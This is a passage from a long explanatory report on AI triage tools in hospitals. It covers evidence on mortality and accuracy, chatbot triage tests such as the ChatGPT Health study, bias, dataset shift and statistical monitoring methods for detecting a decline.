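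These results are hard to believe. The confidence interval around the odds ratio is narrow, at 0.32 to 0.47. By a rough calculation, an interval that narrow requires about 150 deaths among the 6,000 Infermedica patients and 370 among the 6,000 Manchester patients. About 6% of the Manchester group would have died in the emergency department, even though the study reportedly excluded patients who were unstable or needed immediate lifesaving treatment.

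Randomisation should also have produced similar groups. The study used the same clinical criteria to class all patients as good, moderate or poor risk, but 20.0% of the Manchester group were poor risk, against 9.9% of the Infermedica group. The groups are too large for chance to explain this gap. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, or the triage method influenced the classification. The ESI group had nearly the same share of poor-risk patients as the Infermedica group, so this imbalance does not explain why ESI patients also died more often.

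The paper also gives the ESI an error rate of 2.17%, which is impossible if, as it reports, two doctors checked 300 charts per group for triage errors. Six errors would make 2.00% and seven would make 2.33%. The results table lists 130 errors among 6,000 patients, as if the doctors had read every chart. In the satisfaction survey, no patient rated Infermedica below 8 out of 10, and none rated Manchester above 8. The ethics committee approved the study seven months after data collection ended, and the paper describes its design as both randomised and observational.

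Boğa, the only author, declares no ties to the vendors and writes that the study cannot firmly establish cause and effect. A hospital should give the mortality figure almost no weight until other researchers have examined the patient-level data or repeated the study elsewhere.

Reviews that combine many studies mostly address accuracy. In October 2026, Ashour and colleagues published a review of 27 studies. They could pool only four, which gave an AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration in adults. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage. This is fairly good evidence that such models rank patients better than the usual scales.

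A high AUC isn't evidence that a triage algorithm improves care, because the AUC depends on neither the alert threshold nor what nurses do with the score. *Has the Flood Entered the Basement?*, a review of machine learning in laboratory medicine, describes a ward tool with an AUC of 0.884. When its developers tested it on new patients, its high-risk category included only 68 of the 255 who died.

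### Alerts for deterioration and sepsis

Unity Health Toronto developed CHARTwatch after its doctors did badly at predicting patients' deterioration. The system checks general medicine patients every hour. According to *From compute to care*, it pages the medical team and the charge nurse when a patient becomes high-risk, and it emails the charge nurses a patient list twice a day.

In *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration*, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared general medicine admissions before and after a hospital introduced the system. They studied 13,649 of these admissions and 8,470 admissions to specialist units that did not get the alerts, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% of admissions in general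 medicine, and from 2.1% to 1.9% in the specialist units. The alerts may well have helped, but the difference between the two falls is small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence for Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor is stronger. Nurses at a remote centre review each alert and then call a rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the system's staggered launch across 19 hospitals to compare 15,487 stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold after the alerts went live with 28,462 in which a patient reached it before. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the alerts. The two groups were probably quite similar, since the same software identified the patients in both.

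COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, alerts nurses in the emergency department. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two departments before and after its introduction. Deaths among them fell by 17% in relative terms, according to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*. But the study counted only patients with sepsis, so if the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would fall even if the alerts saved nobody.

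Alerts can also follow much simpler rules. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, tested a system that directly alerted a rapid response team when patients on two UK wards had abnormal vital signs. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) before the system was introduced to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%) afterwards. This was another before-and-after study, so other changes on the wards may have contributed.

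Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) randomised hospital units in two US health systems, covering 60,893 stays. Their model, CONCERN, estimates risk partly from how often nurses check on a patient and write notes, because nurses do both more often when they are worried. At any given time, patients in units with the model were 36% less likely to die. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, perhaps because staff recognised deterioration sooner.

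Arabi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, randomised the order in which 45 wards in Saudi Arabia began using a simple rule-based sepsis alert. Among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. So a hospital without machine learning may reduce deaths by making sure someone reacts to abnormal vital signs.

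Other trials found no benefit. *A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration in patients hospitalized on general medical wards* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) studied 20,031 patients in St Louis. The score clearly identified sicker patients, since those who triggered an alert were about five times as likely as others to need intensive care and about nine times as likely to die. But sending the alerts to nurses changed neither outcome. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts sent to a rapid response team* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tested alerts from the same hospital's wards. It also found no fall in deaths, although with 571 patients it could have missed a moderate one.

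Studies of successful tools may also be more likely to be published. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on COMPOSER, points out that few medical AI models are tested in randomised trials and even fewer show a meaningful benefit. The positive trials are good evidence for the tools they tested, as used with the response teams in those trials. A hospital that buys a different model, or has nobody assigned to act on its output, can't assume the same result.

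### Symptom checkers in primary care

Patients' use of digital triage has grown much faster than the evidence about it. In England, people submitted 8.3 million online consultations to general practices in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. Alamoudi and colleagues found four real-world studies in primary care, all of tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. No study of a machine-learned tool or a language model met their criteria, and none of the four systematically measured harm to patients.

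The four studies reported under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The pooled estimate of safe triage was 91%, but its confidence interval ran from 32% to 99.5%, so it provides almost no information.

The Finnish study among them, which had 877 patients, defined safety generously, counting over-triage and the milder forms of under-triage as safe. It rated 97.6% of the tool's advice safe, although the tool chose exactly the same urgency as a nurse 54% of the time. The researchers also reviewed 21 critical assessments individually and found no case in which the advice had compromised a patient's safety. In the Dutch study, 4,456 people answered a survey about an app, but the researchers compared its advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them.

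Abdalhalim and colleagues' review includes a German study of the symptom app Ada with 378 emergency department patients. The app under-triaged 8.9% of them relative to the Manchester scale, and its advice could have put 5.3% in danger. Those patients were already in hospital, so they did not have to rely on the app's advice.

### ChatGPT Health and other chatbots

In February 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that OpenAI's new health chatbot rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York had it rate written cases on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. For cases that needed only home care, its advice was too urgent 65% of the time, though it never recommended going to an emergency department.

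The 52% is 33 out of 64 responses, and all 64 were about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers wrote each case with and without test results and ran each version in 16 variations. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot recommended the emergency department every time. The study shows that the chatbot can fail badly on illnesses whose danger depends on how they develop, but not that it misses half of all emergencies.

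An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the test did not reflect normal use (*ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). People can normally answer the chatbot's follow-up questions, but the researchers required it to give one answer to one message. The company also said that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

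Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this objection. They gave the original cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some runs used the original exam-style prompt. In others, the researchers rewrote the case as a patient might put it and asked for either a normal written reply or a single letter. The table shows how many of 12 responses recommended going to the emergency department immediately:

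| Case | Original prompt | Patient's wording, written reply | Patient's wording, one-letter reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage over all four cases | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Where a cell has two numbers, the two language models that scored the written replies gave different results. Every written reply that counted as under-triage still advised care within 24 to 48 hours. These replies typically said that the patient should be seen the same day, and should go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high or they could not check it. Whether that is a dangerous error or reasonable advice depends on what the patient does next, which neither study measured.

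Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. The patient had used an inhaler four times without relief but could still speak in full sentences. Ashwin Ramaswamy, who led the Mount Sinai study, said any doctor would send such a patient to the emergency department. The doctor who checked Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results did not think sending the patient there was the only defensible answer.

In their retest, Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, and they ran only one of the 16 variations of each case. On that variation, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four cases. Their results undermine the 52% figure as a general error rate but don't show that the product is safe.

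More recent models seem to do better. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant with replies from older models and from other doctors. They judged that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than the older models or the other doctors did. OpenAI ran the comparison itself. It reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

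Outside researchers still find that chatbots under-triage some cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, reports under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports under-triage in 10% of responses from ChatGPT, 16% from Gemini and 22% from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

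High overall accuracy can be misleading when one answer is right for a large share of the cases. Six models averaged 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the cases were emergencies, so a program that always answered "emergency" would have scored 50%.

Users also cannot rely on a chatbot to report low confidence when it is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) records 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged a psychiatric emergency, and in all 23 the chatbot rated its confidence as high.

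All these tests used written cases, in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. Healthcare Brew (2026) mentions a British study in which ordinary chatbots mostly led users to the wrong level of care. This is probably *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,298 UK adults decided what to do about invented medical problems. The models chose the right level of care 56% of the time on average when they were given the full cases. People who consulted the same models were right less than 45% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever method they normally would. Participants often left out important details or did not follow good advice. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but finding out would require repeating the experiment.

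### Harm by false reassurance

When a triage algorithm misses a patient, the patient is usually no worse off than they would have been without it. The algorithm does harm if someone stops worrying about the patient because of the low score. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) explains how missing tests can cause this.

Suppose the 70-year-old man from earlier is developing sepsis, but his symptoms are vague and no doctor suspects it. Nobody orders a lactate test, so the model is missing that result. One team of developers chose to fill such gaps with −9,999. High lactate is a warning sign, so the model in effect received an impossibly healthy result. The man gets a low score, the nurse concludes that he can wait, and the test is delayed further. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock", because the software and the clinician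 reinforce each other's mistakes.

Developers have a reason to do this, because it improves accuracy on past records. In the records that Prasad and colleagues used to build their own models, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. A missing test is therefore strong evidence that a patient does not have sepsis, and the team that used −9,999 reported AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97. But whether a patient is tested depends on the doctors' judgement, so a missing test is misleading when the doctors have overlooked a patient's sepsis.

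Prasad and colleagues describe this as a theoretical risk and did not count patients harmed this way. They do cite a review of 107 prediction models, none of which accounted for doctors choosing whom to test.

One remedy is to use only information that nurses collect from nearly every patient. Prasad and colleagues' model based on age, sex and triage measurements had an AUC of 0.77 on test records. Adding three yes-or-no questions and a question about other illnesses raised the AUC to 0.83. That is lower than 0.97, but the score does not depend on anyone suspecting sepsis first.

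Another remedy is for the algorithm to give no score when it has too little data on a patient. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which labels such patients "indeterminate". A nurse who sees that label knows that nobody has ruled out sepsis, which a low score would not convey.

Irrelevant but reassuring information can have a similar effect on chatbots. The Mount Sinai researchers gave ChatGPT Health the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variations of the case. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

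### Race, sex, age and language

Human triage is already unequal. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) covers 249,829 visits to seven US emergency departments. Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent triage levels than white patients with the same main symptom, yet doctors then evaluated them more intensively, which suggests that they were at least as ill. In the Kaiser Permanente data, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients were 19% more likely than white patients to be under-triaged. Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues warn in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (2023) that a less urgent level can mean a longer wait, less aggressive care and a worse outcome.

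An algorithm could narrow these gaps or copy them. A model trained on nurses' past triage levels may learn their biases. TriageGO is trained on outcomes and does not use race as an input, which removes one source of bias. But some of those outcomes, such as admission to intensive care, are staff decisions. If doctors admit one group less readily, the model will underestimate that group's risk.

Few studies have checked whether triage algorithms make more errors for some groups of patients than for others, and most of those were too small to settle the question. In the written cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the data are compatible with a range from an 8-percentage-point disadvantage for white patients to a 14-point disadvantage for Black patients. The results for men and women were similarly inconclusive. Prasad and colleagues found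 no extra errors for women or for non-white and Hispanic patients, but only 5% to 8% of the patients at their main hospital were Black.

None of the four primary care studies compared triage accuracy between patient groups. Three had recorded age and sex, so they could have compared accuracy by either. The Finnish study collected no demographic data.

Children are largely missing from the evidence on emergency departments. Ashour and colleagues found only two studies of children, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.99, and did not pool the results. Older adults are better represented among hospital patients, but a tool can perform worse for them than its overall results suggest, because serious illness often causes vaguer symptoms in old age.

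Language may matter most for tools that rely on a patient's own description. *AI Triage in Primary Care* argues that a model built mainly on data from majority-language speakers could underestimate how urgently people need care if they describe their symptoms differently. This is plausible, but none of the four primary care studies recorded patients' language. The Mount Sinai team plans to test chatbots in languages other than English.

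## Why does a triage algorithm get worse after it is installed?

Hospitals often leave a triage model unchanged after installing it, while their patients, equipment and working habits keep changing. This causes dataset shift, a mismatch between the data the model was built on and the data it now receives. How much the model's performance suffers depends on what has changed.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift. In the definitions below, x is everything the model knows about a patient, and y is whether the patient is critically ill.

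- Covariate shift is a change in who the patients are. The mix of patients, P(x), changes, but the risk for any given set of readings, P(y|x), does not.
- Label shift is a change in how often the outcome occurs, as with flu in winter. P(y) changes, but P(x|y) does not, so critically ill patients look the same to the model as before.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), so the same readings now imply a different risk. This can happen when a measurement comes to mean something else. Under the strict definition, P(x) stays the same.

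### How each kind of shift does damage

The invented tool from earlier flagged 120 of 1,000 patients and found 40 of the 50 who were critically ill. Suppose that its predicted risks were also right on average. Here is how it might perform after three different changes, with the same software and alert threshold:

| Situation | Critically ill | Flagged | Missed | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Predicted risks |
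|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 50 | 120 | 10 | 80% | 33% | Right on average |
| More older patients | 60 | 132 | 16 | 73% | 33% | Too low on average |
| Critical illness half as common | 25 | 102 | 5 | 80% | 20% | Too high |
| Oxygen readings change meaning | 50 | 110 | 20 | 60% | 27% | Too low for some very ill patients |

In the second row, a nearby hospital closes and the share of patients over 75 rises from a quarter to half. The tool finds 90% of critically ill younger patients but only 65% of older ones. These rates don't change, but overall sensitivity falls because there are more older patients. The positive predictive value stays at 33%, so staff who see only the alerts would notice nothing wrong. Calibration gets worse because the model had always underestimated the risk for older patients and overestimated it for younger ones, and those errors cancelled out until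 the mix changed. If the model had estimated risk correctly for both groups, it would have stayed calibrated.

In the third row, a flu season ends. The tool still finds 80% of critically ill patients and its AUC is the same, but only one alert in five is now correct. The hospital can correct the predicted risks by scaling them all down.

In the last row, nurses start recording oxygen levels after giving oxygen instead of before, so ten critically ill patients whom the tool would have flagged now appear well. The AUC falls too, because the tool ranks these patients below healthier ones. Rescaling every risk would not correct that order, so the hospital has to correct the input or retrain the model. The example combines concept drift with a change in the readings themselves, as real cases often do.

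A model can sometimes still rank patients well by risk after many of the links between their characteristics and death have changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used a Polish intensive care registry covering 2010 to 2020. After adjustment, 15 of 37 such links differed significantly between the earlier and later years. A model built on the earlier patients still ranked the later ones well because these changes partly cancelled out. It overestimated the later patients' risk of death, but the hospitals could have corrected this by re-estimating the baseline risk.

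### Technology, population and behaviour

*Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour.

Their example of a technological change comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which replaced its intensive care record software in 2008. The old system stored heart rate under the code 211 and the new one under 220045. Nurses still measured heart rate, but a model that used code 211 no longer received the measurements. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect on models that predict death, using 21,877 intensive care stays. The AUC fell by as much as 0.29. Most models did not recover quickly even when the researchers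 retrained them every year on all earlier records. Grouping the codes by clinical meaning, so that both heart rate codes fed the same input, limited the fall to 0.06.

In October 2015, the same hospital switched its diagnosis codes from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. For *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues built sepsis models that imitated two commercial products, trained them on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later ones. The AUC of a neural network with inputs like those of Epic's model fell from an initial 0.729 to 0.525 in 2017–2019, barely better than guessing. Without the diagnosis codes, the network still reached 0.671 in those years. When the researchers mixed all the years together, the codes added almost nothing to its accuracy, so including them created a risk for little benefit.

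The codes were only one cause. A simpler model with the same inputs lost 0.08 with or without the codes. Staff were also taking fewer samples for infection early in a stay, and sepsis was appearing later in the records. A network that used only age and vital signs lost 0.016. These models were imitations of Epic's product, so the figures don't measure how much the product itself got worse.

A risk score can get worse when the outcome it predicts becomes less common, as happened at the US Veterans Health Administration. The score used there estimates which primary care patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. It is not a triage desk tool, but the same change would affect one in the same way. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for 7.2 million veterans. Between the first and last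 years of the study, the share who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score still flagged about a tenth of veterans and found about half of those who had the outcome, so its positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. There was no significant decline before the pandemic.

A model's data can change because hospitals record illness differently, even when patients are no different. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of new sepsis codes and payment categories in US Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while recorded deaths among patients with sepsis fell. This suggests that hospitals had begun labelling milder cases as sepsis. A model trained on the older records would then be predicting a different condition from the one doctors were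 recording.

Changes in how clinicians order tests can have a similar effect. Finlayson and colleagues also cite research in which the timing of a laboratory order often predicted outcomes better than the result did. Suppose a model treats an order for a lactate test as a warning sign. If the emergency department starts ordering the test for everyone on arrival, the model will raise the scores of patients whom nobody is worried about.

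### Who would notice first

A governance committee is best placed to notice planned changes and changes that appear only in aggregate data. If other departments tell it, the committee can learn of a software replacement, a new scanner, a coding reform or a new standard set of test orders before the change takes effect. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that IT departments routinely flag any hospital-wide change to systems that feed a model. The committee would also be first to see a gradual rise in patients' average age, or a fall in the model's sensitivity among older patients, because no single nurse sees enough cases to detect either trend.

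Frontline staff would see unplanned changes first. A nurse may notice that a new form has moved a reading to a different field, or that a patient with a fast pulse has a strangely low score the morning after an upgrade. Doctors may notice that scores make sense for ward patients but not for patients in a clinic that has just started using the tool. In the invented department, the nurses would know about the new oxygen routine on the first day, but they might not report it unless someone had told them that the algorithm uses the readings it affects.

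### Updates, thresholds and staffing

Changes to the software around the model can also affect a triage algorithm's performance. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) lists the code that prepares the data, the links to other systems and the software the model depends on. A vendor could change any of these without touching the model or telling the hospital. Such changes may improve performance or worsen it. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, researchers tested breast cancer models on ultrasound data from old and new versions of the imaging software. Two models did better on data from the new version and one did worse.

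The hospital may change the alert threshold. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation sets its own threshold for the sepsis model, and that a higher threshold makes alerts less timely. A manager might raise it after complaints about false alarms. In the invented department, the higher threshold shown earlier would double the number of missed patients. If nobody records the change, auditors could later blame the model.

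Staff cuts can do as much harm without affecting any measure of accuracy. If each of the hypothetical tool's 120 alerts takes ten minutes to check, staff need 20 hours to check them all. If the department can now spare only ten hours and nurses take the alerts in no particular order, they will reach about 20 of the 40 critically ill patients the tool flagged. The tool's sensitivity is still 80%, but only about 40% of critically ill patients get a response. Fewer alerts also get a response if staff have the time but have stopped trusting them.

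A company can replace the whole language model behind a chatbot or voice agent. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) warns that providers may change a model's design, training or safety mechanisms, so that the same question gets a different answer. It recommends recording the exact version tested and repeating the test after any substantial update. A replacement can be an improvement, as OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5 Instant, but even a model that is better on average may be worse at recognising a severe asthma attack, for example, and a hospital that tested only the old version would not know.

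### How often models decline

The best evidence comes from studies that test a model repeatedly over months or years. Besides those already described, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of prediction in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* followed six UK models. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a total of six models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals.

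Two studies used emergency department data. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used triage information from a hospital in Perth, Australia, to predict who would be admitted (*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*). Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) ran a model in silent mode in Amsterdam to predict whether a blood culture would find bacteria (*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*).

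| Study | Period tested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nestor and colleagues | 2003–2012 | AUC fell by up to 0.29, or 0.06 with grouped inputs |
| Yang and colleagues | 2008–2019 | AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Guo and colleagues | 2008–2019 | AUC fell by up to 0.09 for sepsis, and less for death and ventilation |
| *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* | 2017–2019 | Overall performance fell in all six models |
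| Kolla and colleagues | 2016–2021 | Positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3% |
| Williams and colleagues | 2018–2023 | AUC held up, but calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.047 |
| Cabanillas Silva and colleagues | 2018–2021 | AUC did not change significantly, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium |
| Schinkel and colleagues | 2021–2022 | No decline detected |
| Dutta and colleagues | March–August 2024 | No decline detected |

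Five of the nine studies found a fall in accuracy, two found that only calibration got worse, and two found no decline. Five in nine is not a reliable estimate of how many triage algorithms will get worse, because three of the five declines come from intensive care records at one Boston hospital, and the largest fall that Nestor and colleagues found followed a known disruption. A tool can also appear to decline because staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcome it predicted.

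The evidence of stability has limits too. Only the Amsterdam model and the Epic model that Dutta and colleagues tested ran on live data throughout, the first for a year and the second for under six months. The Amsterdam study covered 3,035 visits, and the monthly AUC varied between 0.68 and 0.86, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. Still, the model kept working as COVID-19 rules changed and with 328 COVID-19 patients, a group absent from its training data.

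*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) discusses the more alarming finding that 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs got worse over time. The paper treats decline as a risk rather than a certainty, which fits the clinical studies better.

Even a small fall in AUC can matter to patients. Guo and colleagues estimated that the loss of 0.09 would mean missing one more of the 11 sepsis cases in a typical group of 100 admissions. A model can also get worse in other ways while its AUC holds steady. The Perth model's AUC averaged 0.875 over the six test years, slightly above the 0.860 in training, so an auditor who checked only the AUC would have thought the model was improving. But its forecast of how many beds the hospital would need was wrong by about seven a day on average, compared with almost none in training. At one of the German hospitals, the share of patients who triggered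 a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2% in three years, although sepsis was no more common. Staff there would have had about 45% more alerts to answer. The other hospital's alert rate barely changed, so results from one site are a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere.

Retraining on recent data usually helps. In Perth, retraining every six months reduced the calibration error from 0.047 to 0.026 and the bed error from seven to four, and retraining every three months was no better. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a calibration error of 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. Guo and colleagues tried training methods designed to withstand dataset shift, but these did no better than ordinary training on the same years. Even with retraining, the Perth model's bed forecasts got worse over the six years. Retraining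 also produces a new version of the model, which the hospital should test like any other update.

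## How can a hospital tell that a triage algorithm is failing?

A hospital can find out within hours that a triage algorithm has stopped receiving some of its data, but it may need months to establish that the algorithm is missing more critically ill patients. The early signals are easy to collect but ambiguous. Patient outcomes are better evidence, but they come late, there may be too few of them, and treatment changes them.

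### The signals, from earliest to latest

Missing and late data show up first. Every hour, software can count how many of the model's inputs are missing or out of date. If blood oxygen is normally missing for 2% of patients and an upgrade raises that to 30%, IT staff can see the problem the same day. The count doesn't measure how much the missing data affects accuracy, and it can't detect a reading whose meaning has changed, like the oxygen levels in the earlier example, which nurses began to record after giving oxygen.

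Analysts can check within days, without outcome data, whether the distribution of scores has changed since an earlier period. But they can't tell from the scores alone whether the patients are sicker or the software has a fault. A change in the data may also be harmless, and Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately for changes in the data and declines in performance.

Alert volume is easy to track and directly affects staff. Kolla and colleagues mention a widely used sepsis algorithm that produced more alerts early in the pandemic, which probably disrupted care. But a steady number of alerts is only weak evidence that an algorithm is working. In the oxygen example, the number of missed patients doubled while alerts fell only from 120 to 110 per 1,000 visits, a change that chance alone would often produce.

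Override rates take longer to interpret, because a few weeks of data may reflect a new team or a busy period. The rate can rise because the alerts have got worse or because staff have less time for them, and it can fall because the alerts have improved or because automation bias has increased. Override rates also provide little information about patients the algorithm missed.

Staff can report problems at any time, and their reports are the signal most likely to explain the cause. A nurse who reports that a patient collapsed an hour after getting a low triage score gives the analysts a record to trace. But one report can't establish an error rate, and an absence of reports may only mean that staff don't know where to send them.

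Confirmed outcomes are the only direct evidence on sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, but they are the last evidence to arrive. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives typical delays for four systems in use at a large health care organisation. Transfers to intensive care were recorded within one to three days, sepsis diagnoses within 3 to 14 days, and diagnoses in outpatient clinics within two to eight weeks.

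Kopanitsa also followed the four systems for 18 to 24 months after installation to test whether the early signals give useful warning. Two were triage algorithms, one for deterioration on the wards and one for sepsis. The deterioration model's AUC was 0.82 before installation, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope fell much sooner, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71 over the same periods. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the predictions are too extreme, typically too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The sepsis model's performance changed in almost the same way.

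In both triage models, missing inputs had the strongest link with the decline in calibration. Override rates and changes in patient demographics had almost no link with it. The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed. That link is a good reason to monitor inputs from the first day, although the study covers one organisation and can't prove that missing inputs caused the decline.

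### How many patients it takes to detect a decline

When outcomes arrive, analysts have to decide whether a bad month reflects a real decline or chance. They often use a control chart, which plots a measure over time against a limit. A result beyond the limit triggers an investigation.

Suppose a tool's true sensitivity is 80% and 50 critically ill patients arrive each month. The tool will find 40 of them on average, but the number varies by chance. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 5.7 percentage points. A common limit is three standard errors below the expected value, here 63%. A tool whose sensitivity is still 80% will fall below that limit by chance about once in 33 years.

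The weakness of such a cautious limit is that real declines can stay above it. If sensitivity falls to 65%, the monthly figure will still be above 63% about six times in ten. The odds depend heavily on the number of patients:

| Critically ill patients a month | Standard error (percentage points) | Limit | Chance of an alarm in a given month if sensitivity falls to 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9 | 26% | 5% |
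| 10 | 12.6 | 42% | 9% |
| 50 | 5.7 | 63% | 38% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 72% | 98% |

A small hospital with 10 critically ill patients a month would wait more than ten months on average for an alarm. By then the tool would have missed about 16 more patients than it should have. The hospital with 50 a month would get its alarm in under three months, but after about 20 extra misses. Both hospitals need a similar number of extra misses before they can distinguish the fall from chance. If the small hospital pools a whole year of results, it has about an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

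The same arithmetic applies to small groups of patients inside a large hospital. Suppose five of the 50 critically ill patients each month speak little English, and the tool's sensitivity for them drops from 80% to 40%. Overall sensitivity falls only from 80% to 76%, well within the normal range. A separate chart for the group would include only five patients a month. A large hospital can therefore have good evidence that its tool works on average but almost no evidence about how it works for the patients it is most likely to fail.

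Analysts can tighten the limit, but this causes more false alarms. With a limit two standard errors below 80%, the chance of detecting the fall to 65% in a month with 50 patients rises from 38% to 72%. A tool that is working properly would then trigger a false alarm every two to three years. That is tolerable for one chart, but a hospital with 30 charts covering different tools, units and patient groups would have to investigate about one false alarm a month.

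A sequential test makes better use of the data because it combines evidence across months. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In the example, the tool should miss about 10 of its 50 patients each month. Each month, the analyst subtracts an allowance of 14 from the number missed and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. A total above 5 triggers an investigation. Suppose the tool misses 17, 16 and 18 patients in successive months. Each result is below the ordinary three-standard-error limit of 19 misses, but the running total goes from 3 to 5 to 9, which triggers an investigation in the third month. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the CUSUM would detect it after five months on average, compared with seven for the ordinary limit, and would also raise fewer false alarms.

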